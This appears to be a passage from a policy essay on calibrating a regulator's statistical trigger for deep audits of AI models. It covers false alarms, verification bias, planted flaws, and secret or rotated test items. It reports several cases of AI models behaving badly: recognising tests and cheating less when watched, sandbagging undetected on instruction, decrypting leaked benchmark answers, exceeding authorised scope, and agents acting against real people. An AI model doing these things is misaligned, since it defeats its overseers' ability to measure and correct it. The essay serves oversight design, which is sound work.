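The guarantee covers each model separately, but all models face the same draw. Suppose many models pick the first option when they are unsure, and the makers happened to draw the first option for four of the eight phrases. All those models would then reach a threshold of four at the same time. A regulator screening 495 sound models would average 2.5 false alarms a year, but might get none in most years and dozens in one.

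The shuffling test that Chauvin and colleagues use to detect silent updates also has a false-positive rate fixed by construction, because the auditor does the shuffling. Neither method helps with the 40 routine tests, because the auditor's randomisation doesn't determine how often a sound model gives dangerous advice. The regulator has to measure that rate on sound models.

Suppose it scores 99 of them and escalates any new model that scores worse than all 99. As with Khilar's threshold, this gives a false-positive rate of 1 in 100, but only as an average over all the sets of 99 that the regulator might have drawn. An unlucky set could leave the true rate as high as 3%. To say with 95% confidence that a threshold flags no more than 1% of sound models, the regulator needs more:

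| False alarms among the reference models | Reference models needed to support a claim of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A regulator should not plan on the top row, because a trigger with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5%, half the claimed rate, would still raise at least one false alarm on 299 sound models 78% of the time.

The regulator also can't be sure that its reference models are sound. Suppose it uses last year's 500 models, five of which had an undetected flaw. It counts each model's failures on the worst of its 40 tests and wants a threshold that flags at most 1% of sound models. The right threshold is 15 failures, which about four of the sound models reach. But two or three of the flawed models reach it too, so the apparent false-alarm rate is 1.4%. The regulator therefore raises the threshold to 16, which cuts sensitivity from 54% to 43%.

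A bigger problem is that next year's models may differ from last year's. Suppose a tenth of the sound models have a new writing style that the automated scorer sometimes marks as a failure, so they fail 1.3% of prompts instead of 1%. Under the sensitive trigger described earlier (10 failures on any test, then 19 in 1,000 fresh prompts), each of them has a 28% chance of a deep audit instead of 0.9%. Those 50 models would produce about 14 false alarms, compared with four from the whole programme before. Adding more old reference models doesn't protect against this. The regulator has to keep adding recent models from many developers, and it can include control prompts, like the negative controls in vaccine monitoring, to expose a faulty scorer.

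### Misses that nobody looks for

If the regulator deep-audits only the models that the trigger flags, it learns which alarms were false but not which flawed models passed. Every flawed model it knows about is one that the trigger caught, so the trigger's sensitivity appears to be 100%, whatever its true value.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than people who test negative. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

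Counting only the patients who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%. But 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which suggests about 50 cancers among all 400 such patients. Of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans, 50 had cancer, which suggests about 67 among all 100. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. The same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

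The correction fails when the examiners find very few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. Finding one would make it 87%, and finding none would make it 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a cervical cancer study whose corrected sensitivity was 100% because it found no misses. They calculated that finding one miss would have reduced that to 70%. In their simulations, a study that verified 10% of its 5,000 patients was about as precise as one that verified all of its 100 patients.

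Researchers in some fields never examined the negatives. In two of the three early studies behind American police methods for recognising drugged suspects, they took toxicology samples only from people who had already failed the officers' evaluation, according to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*.

A regulator that spends four of its 20 deep audits on randomly chosen models that passed does better than that, but not by much. About 490 models pass each year, so each random audit stands for about 123 of them. If the trigger has caught five flawed models, a year in which the random audits find nothing gives an estimated sensitivity of 100%, and a year in which they find one flaw gives 4%. Pooling several years helps slowly:

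| Random audits with no flaw found | Time at four a year | Share of passed models that could be flawed | Missed flaws a year at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year | 53% | 258 |
| 20 | 5 years | 14% | 68 |
| 40 | 10 years | 7% | 35 |
| 299 | 75 years | 1% | 5 |

Even if random audits find nothing for ten years, the trigger could still be missing seven flawed models for each one it catches. Random audits can show that a trigger is failing badly, but they can't measure its sensitivity when flaws are rare.

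The regulator needs planted flaws to measure the trigger's sensitivity. It could take open models, train them to fail 3% of prompts on one test, and enter them in the ordinary queue under invented names so that the testers don't know which they are. If the trigger catches 37 of 40 such models, its sensitivity to that flaw is at least 82%, with 95% confidence. Four years of random audits cost $16 million and would give a much less precise figure.

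The regulator should plant flaws of several sizes, as Kaplan (2026) does in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan calibrates a behavioural test as a laboratory would calibrate a scale. Kaplan first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then tests models with known doses of a defect. To create these doses, Kaplan fine-tunes two small open models on medical advice and varies the share that is subtly harmful from none to all. When the test detects no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed.

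Llama 3.1 8B became steadily worse as the dose rose. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, seemed unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful. But when Kaplan switched its reasoning off, Qwen also became steadily worse as the dose rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a sensitivity measured at one reasoning setting may not hold at another.

An early version of the test covered seven traits. The overall score stayed the same because the change was concentrated in a few traits, which is another reason not to rely on a pooled count alone.

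### What a published threshold does to behaviour

Developers can select a model that passes a known threshold. Suppose the test items are public and a developer has ten slightly different versions of a flawed model, all failing 3% of prompts. Each version has about a 7% chance of failing fewer than 10 items on the affected test. If the results are independent, the developer has about a 50% chance of finding a version that passes and can be submitted. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since most developers would pick the version with the best safety scores anyway. Fresh items remove the advantage, because a version that passed the public items by luck is no more likely than the others to pass new ones.

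A developer can also train against a known kind of test. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built an evaluation that checks whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Astra may be much better behaved, but a critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, questions the result because the model may recognise such a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

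Models now recognise tests often enough that a trigger has to allow for it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. The best score in a similar 2025 study by Needham and colleagues was 0.83, or 0.95 on agent tasks, though the two studies used different transcripts. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a model that scores 0.89 could recognise 54% of tests while mistaking 5% of real conversations for tests, and a model that scores 0.76 could recognise 26% at the same error rate.

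Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores show only what a model can detect when prompted. Other studies measure spontaneous recognition. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company searched the internal states of its Mythos 5.2 model during automated behaviour audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

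The change can be rapid. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the research company Neo Research gave one of these models, Kimi K2.6, a score of 60%.

The effect on behaviour varies between models, even in direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding one line that told Claude Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which it cheated from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single test environment, but it suggests that a sensitivity measured on one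 version can be badly wrong for the next.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse, with all six models they studied making safe decisions less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective moved its score substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong objective moved the score in the other. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

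If sound models behave worse in tests, they fail more prompts, but the reference models do too, so calibration corrects for most of the effect. If flawed models behave better in tests, the trigger becomes less sensitive, and calibrating on sound models doesn't show the drop. Testing the trigger on models with planted flaws may not show it either, since a regulator that trains a model to fail 3% of prompts has probably not trained it to behave better when watched. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports that, when OpenAI instructed it to, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected, so an auditor could at least plant that behaviour as well.

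### Secret items and rotated benchmarks

Keeping test items secret protects against tuning only until their first use, because a black-box test has to send each item to the developer's servers. The exception is when someone has switched off the logs, as the European Commission can order. Items also leak in other ways. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes answers to a web-search benchmark that had spread through academic papers, blog posts and code discussions. In some runs, the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

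A regulator that uses fresh prompts every time needs 20,000 for forty tests of 500 prompts each, plus 40,000 for a stock of 1,000 retest prompts per test. Two rounds of testing a year bring the total to 120,000. If each prompt costs $5 to write and check, that is $600,000 a year, less than the cost of one deep audit.

Lost comparability may be a bigger problem. If the new items are slightly harder and sound models fail 1.3% of them, false alarms multiply as they did with the disliked writing style. The regulator has to recalibrate after each rotation by running the new items on its reference models. It could instead flag the worst-scoring models in each round, which needs no recalibration, but it would then miss a decline that affected every model at once. Keeping a quarter of the items from the previous round lets it compare results across years.

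Mixing published and secret items also lets auditors test whether a model was tuned to the published ones. Suppose a model takes 10,000 of each, drawn from the same source. If it fails 1% of the secret items and tuning has halved its failure rate on the published ones, it should fail about 100 secret items and 50 published ones, a gap of about four standard deviations. The published half could also include DyePack's marked questions.

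A model can still recognise a test whose items have been kept secret, because unfamiliar items can look artificial. Making the items more realistic might prevent this. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated coding environment for this purpose, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish its transcripts from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* goes further. It takes recent real conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them.

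An outside regulator would struggle to copy that. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually can't share users' private conversations, so the most informative evidence often stays with the developer. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that without such data, the regulator also can't confirm that its own tests are realistic. The developer could run the regulator's scoring program on its own logs and return only the counts, but the regulator would need some way to check that the logs are complete.

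Developers could also keep descriptions of specific tests out of training data. Cam (2026) proposes this in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, but says the case for it so far rests largely on intuition and conceptual arguments. Keeping them out would be harder if the trigger's rules were public, but a regulator could publish the error rates, thresholds and procedure while withholding the test items and scenario descriptions.

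### The invented programme in full

The regulator first declares its costs and targets. A wasted deep audit costs $1 million, and the regulator sets the cost of a missed flaw at $100 million. Each round of testing should catch at least 90% of models that fail 3% of prompts on one test. At most 1% of sound models, or about five, should set off a false alarm each year.

The regulator tests every model in January and July, so it allows a 0.5% chance of a false alarm per round. Split evenly over 40 tests, that is 0.0125% per test. A single 500-prompt test would then need a threshold of 16 failures, which would miss more than half of flawed models, so the regulator adds an intermediate test. If a model fails 10 or more prompts on any test, the regulator retests it on that subject with 1,000 new prompts from another source and a different scorer.

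A sound model has a 3.1% chance of reaching the first threshold on each test. To keep the overall false-alarm rate within 0.0125%, the retest may flag at most 0.4% of sound models. A retest threshold of 19 failures would flag 0.69% and a threshold of 20 would flag 0.33%, so the regulator chooses 20. A flawed model has a 93% chance of failing the first test and a 98% chance of failing the retest, which gives a sensitivity of 91% per round. A first threshold of 9 and a retest threshold of 21 would raise sensitivity to 93% within the same false-alarm limit, but would double the number of retests.

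If the regulator follows Kaplan's advice and tests each model with reasoning on and off, 80 tests share the budget instead of 40. Raising the retest threshold to 21 keeps them within that budget and lowers sensitivity only from 91% to 90%.

The 20 deep audits divide into 12 for the trigger, up to 4 for models that experts find suspicious, and 4 for models drawn by public lottery from those that passed. Audits that the trigger doesn't use go to the lottery at the end of the year. If more than 12 models cross the threshold, which happens about one year in 20 when five models are flawed, those with the fewest failures wait for the next year's budget. These are the expected results, assuming that the flaws are present all year and that the experts use all their audits:

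| Expected yearly outcome | 5 of 500 models flawed | 1 in 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Retests | about 1,250 | about 1,250 |
| Flawed models escalated by the trigger | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Sound models escalated by the trigger | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Predictive value of the trigger | 55% | 11% |
| Audits chosen by experts | 4 | 4 |
| Audits chosen by lottery | 7 | 11.4 |
| Flawed models missed | 0.04 | 0.004 |
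| Flawed models escalated if they fail 2% of prompts, not 3% | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The trigger misses almost no flaws in the seventh row because each flaw is present for two rounds of testing. A flaw introduced by a spring update is present only for the July round, so the trigger has a 9% chance of missing it that year.

A cautious regulator should expect something closer to the last row. That row describes a model with a milder flaw, but it also describes one that would fail 3% of prompts in real use, recognises half the prompts as tests and behaves like a sound model on those. The trigger would miss half of such models. It would miss a backdoor that never shows in routine tests almost every time, and only audits chosen by experts or by lottery are likely to reach it.

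Under the declared costs, auditing a model from the lottery is justified only if more than 1% of the models that passed have a hidden flaw that a deep audit would find. The regulator may well believe the share is lower. In that case, it would be auditing to gain information rather than to catch flaws, and in the 1-in-1,000 version it might reasonably save some of the unused audits.

Before the first round, the regulator runs the whole procedure on its reference models. With about 500 of them, it should see two or three false alarms, which is enough to check the overall false-alarm rate of 0.5% per round but not each test's share of it. If prompts within a test are strongly correlated, there will be more false alarms than the binomial figures predict, and the regulator will have to raise the thresholds. The regulator also enters 20 planted models in each round.

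The rule states in advance when the regulator will revise it. It does so every autumn, after the July results, and the changes apply from January. It also opens an early review if one of these things happens:

- Deep audits show that nine or more of the year's alarms were false, which would happen by chance in about one year in 50.
- The trigger finds 32 or fewer of the 40 planted flaws, which is about as unlikely.
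- An audit from the lottery uncovers a flaw that the routine tests should have shown.

Revisions to the trigger do not change the outcome for a model that has already taken the tests. Otherwise, a developer whose model had just crossed the threshold would have an incentive to argue that the threshold was wrong.

### Rules against expert judgement

A regulator could skip most of this and let experienced auditors decide which models look worrying, much as EU law leaves the decision to officials. Experts can react to signs nobody thought to put in a rule. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute discovered that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that the first clue was unusual outgoing data transfers, which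 the institute's security team noticed, rather than a test score. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying it "did not anticipate" the extent and severity of the agents' activity.

Fixed definitions can also exclude an event that clearly deserves attention. California's reporting law, for example, did not cover the breach at Hugging Face. A model that has learned to pass the tests may still say something odd in a long conversation with an expert.

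But a fixed rule lets a developer work out its chance of a deep audit before it submits a model, and lets outsiders check that the regulator treated two companies alike. It also protects officials from pressure, which comes mostly from developers. A company about to release a model has a strong financial reason to avoid an audit, while the people a hidden flaw might harm don't know to ask for one.

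When experts have discretion to order and cancel deep audits, wrongly ordering one wastes $1 million, but wrongly cancelling one may let through a flaw priced at $100 million. In the version with five flawed models, the odds that an escalated model is flawed are about 5 to 4. Cancelling makes sense only if further evidence brings those odds below 1 to 100, so the evidence would have to be about 120 times as probable from a sound model as from a flawed one. In the 1-in-1,000 version, it would have to be 12 times as probable. Experts may sometimes have evidence that strong, but a reassuring meeting with the developer does not provide it.

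In the invented programme, a model that crosses both thresholds therefore gets a deep audit, and no expert or official can waive it. Experts can also send up to four other models a year to deep audit for any reason related to safety.

Sometimes an alarm has an obvious innocent explanation, such as a scorer that counts a new formatting style as a failure. Even then, the experts are not allowed to excuse the model. They can correct the scorer, rerun the test for every model that took it, and apply the trigger to the new counts. This helps every developer affected by the same error, including those who didn't raise it, and may catch a flawed model that the faulty scorer had helped to pass.

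The power to escalate needs limits too, because an official could use it to punish a company. The expert writes down the reason before the audit starts, the developer can see it afterwards, and the regulator publishes how many expert choices led to confirmed flaws. Audits chosen by lottery provide a fair comparison for the experts' record. Ten years would yield up to 40 expert audits and, in the version with five flawed models, about 70 lottery audits. If the expert audits found four flaws and the lottery audits found none, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided less than 2% of the time. If the experts did no better than the lottery, the regulator could assign their four audits a year by lottery instead.
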